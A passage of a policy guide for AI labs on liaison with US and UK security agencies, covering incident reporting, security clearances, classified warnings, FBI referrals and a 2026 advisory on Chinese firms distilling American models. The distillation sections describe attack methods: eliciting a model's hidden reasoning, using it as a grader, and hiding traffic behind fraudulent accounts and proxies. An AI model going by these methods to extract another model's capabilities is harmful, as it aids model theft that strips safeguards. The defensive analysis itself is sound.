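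**Retention.** The Act requires limits on how long agencies keep indicators that contain personal information. The lab can ask for a deletion date for other material, but federal records law may prevent an agency from promising one, so the practical way to limit what agencies keep is to send them less.

Security teams label individual reports with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international convention that tells recipients how far they can pass something on:

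| Marking | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Act requires only non-federal recipients to respect a sender's lawful restrictions. Federal agencies generally honor TLP markings in practice, but a lab should not expect TLP:RED to keep an indicator inside CISA when the Act's procedures call for sending it to seven bodies.

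### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom divides the work more neatly, so a lab would have a different first contact for a hacked server, a worrying approach to an employee and a new model. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It takes incident reports from any organization, and its free Early Warning service alerts organizations to signs of an attack on their networks. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on insiders, physical security and approaches by foreign spies. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models and is the natural place to discuss their capabilities.

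Section 19 of the UK's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help them do their jobs, without breaching a duty of confidence. The provision has no expiry date and isn't limited to technical indicators, so it could cover model capabilities, although data-protection law still applies. But an agency that obtains information for one of its functions can use it for any of the others, so a lab that wants narrower use has to negotiate limits with the agency.

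Section 19 doesn't cover disclosures to the AI Security Institute, because the institute isn't an intelligence agency. Unlike GCHQ and MI5, the institute's department is also subject to freedom-of-information requests. The department could cite exemptions for confidential or commercially sensitive information, but a lab should agree confidentiality terms before it sends anything.

### An example: a suspicious login

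Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, someone logs in to a US lab's code repository with a research engineer's account, from a rented server abroad. That week, someone also tried to log in to four other employees' accounts from the same server. The security team phones the engineer, who was asleep, then cuts off the session and saves the logs. It finds no sign that the intruder copied any files or that the engineer was involved.

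The lab first files a report through CISA's web form. The report gives the server's address, the times and the method, but leaves out the engineer's name and what the repository holds, since neither would help anyone else spot the intruder. The lab marks the report TLP:AMBER, which gives CISA limited freedom to warn others who need it, and labels the contents as proprietary. Before the lab sends the report, someone rereads it on the assumption that all seven bodies will see it.

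Next, the lab calls the FBI field office, because breaking into an account is a crime and agents can use legal process to get records from the company that rented out the server. If the lab has a contact at the NSA, it follows up on the report already on file by asking whether the agency recognizes the address. By the afternoon, the lab can send other labs a TLP:GREEN version with only the address and the method.

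If the logs had implicated the engineer, the lab would have called the FBI first and held back the wider reports to avoid alerting a suspect. If the account had belonged to a customer, the lab would have had to check what user information it could legally share.

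## Getting lab staff cleared and vetted

Much of what the NSA and the FBI know about foreign spies is classified, and officials can normally share it only with people who hold a security clearance. A clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information at a given level, usually Secret or Top Secret. Intelligence from intercepted messages is often also restricted as sensitive compartmented information, which requires further approval.

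A clearance lets someone receive government secrets, while a lab vets staff to decide whom to trust with its own. Model weights belong to the company and normally aren't classified, so an engineer may be able to copy them without ever having had a government background check. A lab can't fix this by getting everyone cleared, because agencies only clear people who need to see government secrets.

### From sponsor to clearance

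Before its staff can see classified information, a lab normally needs a facility clearance, a government decision that the company may work with such information. The lab cannot apply for one itself. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a government contracting office or an already cleared company to sponsor the lab, which must need the access for government work.

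That need can arise without a sale. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018) counts a memorandum of understanding as a qualifying agreement, so a security partnership under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might be enough. But the FBI agent or NSA analyst a lab knows best may have no power to sponsor it, so the lab should ask early which office would make the request.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these cases for the Pentagon and many other agencies, then examines the company. The senior manager in charge, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats each need their own clearance. Since only US citizens are eligible, a lab with a foreign chief executive might have to put its classified work in a subsidiary run by someone else. DCSA could still decide that the parent company needs a clearance too.

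Foreign ownership is likely to be the hardest test for a lab that has raised money abroad. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* explains that the company answers nine questions about foreign interests, and a "yes" to any of them opens a review. Under the eCFR, if DCSA finds that the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, it must treat the company as ineligible until suitable safeguards are in place. One safeguard might be to keep a foreign investor's board member away from classified work.

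DCSA aims to finish 90% of these company reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork and the rest within 30. It allows an average of 45 days for any safeguards. These are only targets, and Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that the agency has also said it is "unable to provide a timeline". The same source reports that DCSA returns 67% of packages as incomplete. A lab may therefore save more time by preparing its paperwork carefully than by having a well-placed contact.

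The employee first fills out a long questionnaire about matters such as past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money and drug use. Investigators check records and interview relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbors. An adjudicator then uses government-wide guidelines to decide whether the person is eligible. The lab can nominate employees while DCSA is still examining the company, but they can't see classified information until both they and the company are approved.

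ClearanceJobs, a news site about clearances, reported DCSA's latest average times for company employees from a 2026 advisory committee meeting:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The clearance decision now takes longer than the investigation, so a lab shouldn't promise an employee a start date when the investigation interviews finish. These times exclude the facility clearance. A lab without one should probably allow most of a year for its first Top Secret clearance, and longer if it has foreign investors.

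Official reports also contain much lower numbers. For January to March 2026, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the body overseeing vetting reform, gives 148 days for the group that includes Top Secret cases and 85 for the group that includes Secret ones. These figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases. They also mix company employees with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The figures of 197 and 243 days are therefore the better guide for a lab.

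Once cleared, the employee enters continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records alert security officials to possible problems. This has almost entirely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. It catches problems sooner, but an unresolved alert can stop a trusted employee from moving to a new project. Company representatives complained at the same meeting that DCSA gives them no reliable estimate of how long an alert will take to resolve.

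### Faster options

A lab with a facility clearance can usually get a cleared employee fastest by hiring someone who already holds a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the time to accept an already vetted person within the Pentagon at up to two days. Moves between agencies can take weeks or months, according to LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. Someone who has gone more than 24 months without access needs a new clearance.

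An agency can also grant an interim clearance after an initial review of the application. LawAI's experts said this can save several months, though some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. Interim clearances are different from the "preliminary determinations" in official statistics, which let about 80% of newly vetted workers start their jobs early but don't by themselves entitle them to see classified information.

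An agency can request a limited facility clearance for a company that covers one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. This might suit a lab that wants help with one foreign threat and has no other classified work.

The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate program for sharing classified cybersecurity information with companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. The eCFR gives banks and power plants as examples. A lab could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector, but it should ask the department whether it qualifies before counting on this program.

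An agency can arrange a one-time read-in for a single briefing. Officials make some quick checks, have the person sign a secrecy agreement, hold the briefing in a secure room and then end the access. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances to join a classified video conference about attacks on their websites. A read-in makes sense for a chief executive who has to approve an expensive response to a threat, but it works poorly for the security staff who must follow that threat for months, because the agency has to approve each new briefing.

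### Who is shut out

Non-citizens can't get US clearances, though an agency can sometimes give them limited access by other means. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fewer than 70% are ineligible, because that figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Labs don't publish figures for their own staff.

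Some citizens will be denied clearance or choose not to apply. LawAI found that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after several years, and suggested that these drug rules may especially put off people in Silicon Valley. Close foreign contacts can also count against an applicant.

As a result, the people at a lab who are allowed to hear a classified warning may not be the ones who understand what the spies are after. If the warning concerns a training method, the engineer who designed it may be a Canadian on a work visa. A lab should therefore try to get both its security managers and at least one citizen who knows the research well cleared.

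### What "assisting with personnel vetting" could mean

Training would raise fewer legal problems than any other form this help could take under NSPM-11. FBI agents could teach a lab's security staff how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers and which approaches employees should report, without giving the lab information about any individual.

Labs would probably get more from an answer about a particular person. Just Security suggests that the government keep any sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Unless an exception applies, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent. A lab that wants this kind of check should get the employee's written consent first.

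State law makes private checks harder. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that orders a background report from an outside firm to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written authorization and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that employers shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. A spy could learn from the report what had given them away, but an innocent candidate who never sees it can't correct a mistake in it. A recommendation from a federal agency may fall outside the California law, which is one attraction of government help.

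Discrimination law limits what the lab can do with the answer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship. Both laws have exceptions for certain government requirements, but a voluntary partnership imposes no such requirement, so a lab probably couldn't use it to justify rejecting everyone born in China.

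The safer course is to apply the same standard to everyone in a given role. Just Security recommends checking most foreign employees only for immigration status and against government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests related to weapons or hacking would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with agents of certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. Asking citizens in those roles the same questions would make the system easier to defend, and would also cover an American engineer with gambling debts, for example. Questions about contacts abroad will still weigh more heavily on immigrants with family there, so the lab needs to show why each question matters for the job.

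An unexplained refusal from an agency would be the hardest answer for a lab to handle. A lab that fired the employee might have to defend itself in court without knowing the evidence behind the refusal. Its legal position would be stronger if it moved the employee to less sensitive work on the same pay and asked the agency to reconsider, though the employee could still bring a claim.

Export rules do depend on nationality. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company had to cut off its own foreign staff. Officials lifted the controls on June 30. A lab therefore needs to know which employees would require an export license, but it should keep that record separate from its judgments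 about who is trustworthy.

### The reserve of outside experts

NSPM-11 also plans an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it will consist of "top non-governmental experts", and the memorandum says they would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, but the deadline did not require it to be running by then. The reserve does not appear to have launched.

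Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the plan as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently employ all the AI experts a crisis would require. LawAI had proposed a similar corps in 2025. Its members would get clearances in advance, train together and keep their ordinary jobs. They would join the government for short periods, with job protection like that of military reservists. Preparing early matters because even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months.

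Company equity is a serious obstacle. Federal conflict-of-interest rules can bar officials from matters that affect their own finances, and few researchers would sell their shares in a lab to do a few weeks of public service. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested". The reserve is also a poor way for labs to get their own staff cleared, because a reservist's clearance would serve the government's needs, and what the reservist learned on duty would stay with the government.

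### Which labs have cleared staff

OpenAI has been the most explicit about using cleared staff. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use the company's models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Outside commentary in Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help test and harden models for national security use, but it doesn't make clear who employs the specialists. Neither account mentions using cleared staff to receive warnings about spies.

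Labs may have more cleared people than they announce. A company is not allowed to use its facility clearance for advertising, though it can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Job listings are therefore a better source than press releases, but they don't show how many cleared people a lab already has.

### The costs of clearance

Cleared employees can't share classified information with uncleared colleagues, even if those colleagues run the system under attack. This can cause delay and resentment, especially when a manager rejects a plan and can't explain why. Clearing a few people in each important team helps, as does asking the agency for a version of the information that uncleared staff can read. Neither measure removes the problem, and even cleared employees can see a particular secret only if they need it for their work.

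The duty of secrecy lasts for life, so an employee who leaves the lab or falls out with the government still can't publish what was in a briefing unless the government declassifies it. The standard agreement doesn't cover a person's general skills or unclassified work, so a cleared researcher can still change jobs and publish. But a researcher who has seen classified work close to their own may have trouble remembering where an idea came from. Some will reasonably refuse a clearance for that reason, and a lab shouldn't make their careers depend on having one.

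The government can also withdraw access, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, as part of an action against one of its executives, the former CISA director Chris Krebs. The company said fewer than ten employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. An AI lab can similarly limit its exposure by ensuring its ordinary defenses work without classified help, though it would still lose the government's warnings. A lab could also lose access if it lost a government contract, since officials can end a facility clearance once the company no longer needs access.

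### An example: a secret warning

A lab has forty people on its security team, two of whom hold Secret clearances. An FBI agent asks both to come to the local field office to read a classified report. They can't read it at work because a facility clearance doesn't include permission to store classified papers, and the lab has never sought that separate approval.

The report is about the company that maintains the lab's remote-login system. A foreign intelligence service has taken over some of that company's support accounts and plans to use them to reach a server that holds model weights. The report also explains how US intelligence learned of this.

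The two now know which accounts to shut off, but they can't tell the other thirty-eight why. If they block only those accounts, the spies may realize they have been exposed, which could endanger the source. So before leaving the field office, they ask the agent what they may do and what reason they may give. The agent agrees they can bring forward a routine review of every outside supplier's access. They can also search the login records themselves, but several months of records will take two people days.

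The agent can help much more by getting them a tear line. This is a version of the report with a lower classification, often unclassified, that gives the useful facts but leaves out how the agency learned them. The name comes from paper reports that had the shareable text below a line so the reader could tear it off. In this case, the unclassified text says that hackers are abusing suppliers' support accounts to enter AI companies' networks. It lists four internet addresses and recommends checking all support logins since October 1.

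All forty people, including the non-citizens, can now work on the problem. They search the records, reset the support accounts and require a manager's approval for each new session. The text doesn't name the foreign service or the server that the service is targeting. The two cleared employees know both, and with the agent's agreement they assign their best investigator to that server as part of a wider check.

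The agency that produced the intelligence has to approve the wording of a tear line, which can take longer than the lab can wait. A lab should therefore ask, when it first agrees terms with an agency, for every classified warning to arrive with a tear line already written.

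## Receiving and acting on warnings about foreign spying

A warning usually starts with partial evidence, such as an NSA intercept of hackers discussing a target or a list of American companies that FBI agents find on a seized server. Several officials then have to act before anyone phones the lab, and any of them can delay or stop the warning.

### Deciding whether to tell the lab

The first obstacle can be working out whom to warn. NSA reports normally hide the names of American people and companies, so an official at another agency may read only that hackers have targeted "a US company". To warn that company, the official has to ask the NSA for the name and give a reason.

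The agency that collected the information also has to agree to its release, and may refuse for fear of exposing its source. The FBI may want to keep watching the attackers to identify them or gather evidence, and the lab stays vulnerable in the meantime.

US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, but that duty doesn't cover the theft of model weights. A 2013 executive order comes closer to promising warnings to victims of hacking. It told officials to have agencies write unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and deliver them quickly, but it wouldn't cover a foreign service that courts an engineer with conference invitations.

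Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 leaves out the FBI, but *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memo directs the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. An agent can cite that directive as a reason to call a lab, but it doesn't require the agent to pass on any particular warning.

### Declassifying and delivering it

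Agencies can usually warn a lab without formally declassifying a report. They can brief a cleared employee or write a less sensitive version, such as a tear line. Formal declassification requires the official who classified the report, or someone with authority over that decision, to conclude that it no longer needs protection.

They can also look for the same fact somewhere that isn't secret. Suppose an intercept shows that hackers used a certain server. A security company may already have published the server's address, or the lab's own logs may show a connection to it. The agent can then suggest that the lab check its logs for a particular week, so that the lab finds the evidence itself.

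Officials who edit a warning tend to leave out who is behind the attack and how sure the agency is, so the lab should ask whether a cleared employee could read a fuller version.

The warning can reach the lab in three main ways:

- **A private briefing** suits a complicated threat, because the lab can ask questions.
- **A victim notification** is a short notice, often from an FBI field office or CISA, that hackers have broken into a particular company or are trying to. It may contain little more than an internet address and a date. Since a spy could pose as an agent, the lab should call back on the field office's published number before discussing anything.
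- **A public advisory** reaches every lab at once, along with the attackers and many people who have no use for it. WaterISAC, which circulates security information among water utilities, summarized the September 2026 advisory on distillation, and few of its members can have a frontier model to protect.

### What the lab does next

The lab should copy the relevant logs before it blocks anything, because intruders who notice the block may erase their traces. It should then ask the agent who gave the warning when the activity happened, how confident the agency is, what the lab may do without exposing the source, and whom it may tell.

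Labs often cannot check a warning about an old break-in because they have already deleted the relevant records. If a lab keeps login records for 90 days and the break-in happened five months ago, nobody can establish what the intruders did. A lab that hopes to receive warnings should probably keep login records for at least a year.

After searching, the lab can close accounts, replace passwords and keys, or cut off a supplier. It should tell the agency the result, even if it found nothing, since that helps analysts judge their source.

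### What distillation takes

The distillation advisory (AA26-251A), issued on September 8, 2026, is the most detailed public warning US agencies have given AI labs. Distillation works differently from breaking into a server.

A company can distill a rival's model without access to its weights. It sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to answer in the same way. For example, training a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions to 100,000 programming problems teaches it to produce similar solutions, and also makes it better at problems that weren't in the set.

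Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models, and the labs object when it happens.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes methods for extracting more than answers from a model. A model learns more when it also sees how to reach an answer, so labs often hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. It could use those grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Distillers may also want the stronger model to invent tens of thousands of practice tasks for this kind of training.

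A White House memo in April 2026 conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic is more worried that they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons.

### From the labs' accusations to the White House memo

In the DeepSeek case, the labs warned the government first. OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters quoted OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", which disguise where a request comes from.

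Anthropic published a fuller account on February 23. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
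| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Yusuf Mahmood told the House China committee that all the major American AI companies had made similar accusations by April. The White House responded on April 23 with a memo to federal agencies, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

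Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists four commitments Kratsios made in the memo. The administration would tell American AI companies about distillation attempts, including "the tactics employed and actors involved". It would also help companies coordinate with one another, work with them on best practices, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The first commitment matters most for liaison because it includes naming those responsible. But the quoted text doesn't specify which agency should warn companies, or how soon.

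A day later, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates the accusation to July, while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

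### What the agencies alleged in September

The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, and for each one they listed American models that it had distilled:

| Company | When | American models | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families | Training data for R1 and V3, including legal work, writing and agents |
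| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering and math skills; data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service skills for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models, and three Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
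| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five from the GPT-5 family | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies' total, billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, is vaguer than Anthropic's count for its own models seven months earlier.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies had to get access by other means. They sent some requests through fraudulent accounts on the labs' own programming interfaces. They sent others through cloud companies that resell American models, or through aggregators, which offer many models through one service and automatically strip out data about the user. The agencies also describe a gray market of "transfer stations", proxies that resell access at a discount and hide the buyer's location. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more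 than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Some of the access came through ordinary premium subscriptions, which the companies bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work across them. When a lab blocked one route, the distillers' software switched to another.

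### The recommended defenses

The agencies' first recommendation is that labs improve detection. A lab should look for subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one person could, and for new accounts that hit their limits immediately. It should also compare timing and behavior across groups of accounts, since each account may look harmless alone. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. This prompt becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

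The second recommendation is to give suspected distillers subtly worse training material. A lab might shorten the reasoning it shows or reach a correct answer by an unusual route. The agencies advise against telling these users, who could then look for another way to get access, but they want labs to tell legitimate safety researchers about any changes. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. This is a serious problem, because a company running a large benchmark can look like a distiller. A lab could reduce the harm by altering answers only when several independent signs point to distillation, and by having a person review the largest accounts.

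The third is for labs, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't name anyone to organize this. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that labs were sharing little about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. Those two agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they stated that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

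### What the agencies added

Much of the advisory would have been familiar to Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic's February post had already described the prompts asking for imagined reasoning and MiniMax's 24-hour switch. Anthropic had also publicly accused Alibaba before the advisory came out.

The clearest additions are the allegations against StepFun and Z.AI and the lists that show several labs' models together. Each lab can study its own traffic but normally can't see a competitor's, so OpenAI could learn from the lists that a company using its models had also targeted Claude. The agencies also described four techniques missing from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalog of attacks on AI systems. These include the pooled subscriptions and software that automatically picks the cheapest route to a model.

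Some of the claims may have come from intelligence, since a lab can see the answers it sends out but usually can't see what the recipient does with them. The agencies assert that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. They may have had information from inside the company, or they may have inferred this from the timing and the model's behavior. They didn't disclose which, so another lab can't tell how reliable the claim is.

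The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. Heavy use shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much of a model's ability came from it. In the spring, Just Security noted that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab, and the advisory's argument from volume doesn't really establish this either. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, although it may have relied more on other labs' models.

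The agencies were careless with some details. They date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so they may have mixed in later activity. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, which several labs had made independently, but a lab should check the dates against its own logs before relying on them.

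### How China and outside experts responded

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Neither embassy statement addressed the technical evidence.

Outside commentators mostly accepted that distillation had happened but questioned how the agencies presented it. Several focused on the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and The Next Web warned against treating awareness as control. American intelligence reports conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt even about awareness.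 Labs therefore have reason to treat the six companies as aggressive, well-resourced competitors without assuming that Chinese intelligence services run their accounts.

CyberScoop noted that American labs face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. The lawsuits affect how much sympathy the labs deserve, but a lab still has good reason to stop fraudulent accounts.

The April memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that coming US–China talks on AI security explained the September date. If so, diplomacy may have influenced when labs got the information. Whatever the reason for the timing, labs can't rely on public advisories to arrive quickly.

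### Telling a useful warning from a late or vague one

A warning is timely if the lab can still prevent some of the harm. By that standard, the September advisory was very late on DeepSeek, whose listed campaign had ended more than a year earlier, and late on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already released. It was more timely on Z.AI, whose activity the agencies dated to mid-2026. Anthropic's own detection of MiniMax was timelier than any of these because it came before MiniMax released the model it was training.

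A specific warning lets someone start a search the day it arrives. An engineer can write a query for "new accounts that reach their limits immediately," but not for "Chinese companies are distilling American models." A private message listing the accounts behind one transfer station would be better still.

It is hard to judge whether a warning led a lab to act, because the lab might have acted anyway. The lab can keep a log of when the activity happened, when the warning arrived, whether the security team already knew, and what the team changed as a result. For example, a lab might receive twelve warnings in a year, of which it already knew about five, found four too vague to check, and closed accounts it hadn't suspected because of the other three. Those three would be the best reason to keep the channel, and the lab could raise the four vague ones with the agency. A search that finds nothing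 can still be worth the effort if the warning was specific enough to rule something out.

No lab or agency appears to have published figures like these, so outsiders cannot tell how often labs receive useful warnings. The indirect evidence is discouraging. In February, Anthropic credited its own data and industry partners with helping it identify the distillers, and mentioned the authorities only as recipients of information, though it may have received government help that it didn't disclose. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records of cyber victim notifications were too unreliable to show whether every victim had been told.

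The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, could produce better evidence. It would create a voluntary, confidential channel for labs to report distillation to the government. It would also require officials to assess the help they give model owners and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. Those reports would be more informative if they included the number of warnings labs acted on as well as the number sent.

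## Referring a suspected insider or break-in to the FBI

A lab may find evidence before any agency does, such as a log of an engineer copying files at midnight or an odd device spotted by a guard. No general federal law requires the lab to tell the FBI about a theft from itself, although other laws may require it to notify regulators or customers. But covering up the crime can itself be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of concealing a felony and obstructing a federal inquiry after he hid a data breach. Staff at a lab that decides not to call the FBI still shouldn't disguise what happened or mislead an agency that asks.

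### The first hours

The lab should first suspend any automatic deletion of logs, chat messages and camera footage. Someone should copy what is relevant and write down who handled each item and when, because prosecutors may later have to prove that nobody altered the evidence. Untrained staff shouldn't switch on a suspect's laptop to look through it, since that can change the files. If the lab finds a hidden recorder, removing it may alert the person who planted it, but leaving it in place lets it keep recording. The lab could leave it for a short time and quietly move sensitive meetings elsewhere.

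Only a handful of people should know at this stage, usually the head of security, the general counsel, one senior executive and whoever is running the technical search. They need a channel the suspect can't read, which may rule out the company's own chat system. The suspect's manager can often be told later. Keeping the group small also protects the employee from gossip if the suspicion is wrong.

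If a lawyer directs the investigation, attorney-client privilege can keep much of the lab's analysis confidential, though it doesn't cover the underlying facts. Lawyers can also stop staff from breaking the law while they investigate. A lab can normally search its own laptops and accounts if its policies allow it, but it can't legally break into an engineer's private email or a hacker's server. California generally makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so a lab that installs a camera to catch an eavesdropper should leave the sound off.

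Once the FBI is involved, staff should check with the lab's lawyer before opening anything that belongs to the suspect. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and courts can treat a company as the government's agent if it searches something at the FBI's request.

### Calling early or waiting

The best reason to call early is that the FBI can get evidence the lab can't. Agents can require a cloud company to preserve an account for 90 days while they seek a warrant. They can search a home, and prosecutors can subpoena travel and bank records. Agents may also recognize a name or a server from another case, which a lab looking at one employee can't do. And they can arrest someone who is about to leave the country.

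A lab that calls the FBI within an hour of noticing suspicious activity may not yet know whether anyone committed a crime. An engineer who copied 3,000 files could be stealing them or backing up work before getting a new laptop. Reviewing the logs for a day or two may settle the question, and a mistaken referral can badly hurt an innocent person. In 2015 prosecutors dropped their case against a Temple University physicist after experts explained that the prosecutors had misunderstood the technology. The risk of such a misunderstanding is probably at least as high in AI research, which few FBI agents can evaluate without help.

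Once the lab has reported a case to the FBI, it can't withdraw it, and agents may want the suspect left in place while they watch. Prosecutors choose the charges and decide when to announce them. Rivals, investors and the rest of the staff then learn that somebody got past the lab's security.

A trial may expose some of the secrets the lab wanted to protect. The Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law on trade-secret theft, requires judges to protect trade secrets during a case, and the lab can explain under seal why something should stay confidential. But defense lawyers still need to see the evidence, and jurors must hear enough to decide whether the information was secret and valuable. Prosecutors must also prove that the lab took reasonable measures to protect the information, which gives the defense a reason to attack the lab's security.

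A lab should probably call the FBI within a day if the suspect might leave the country, if important evidence is outside the lab's systems, or if a foreign state may be involved. It can take longer if the problem looks like carelessness. The lab's lawyer can describe the facts to an agent without naming the employee and ask what the FBI would want to do.

### What investigators may see

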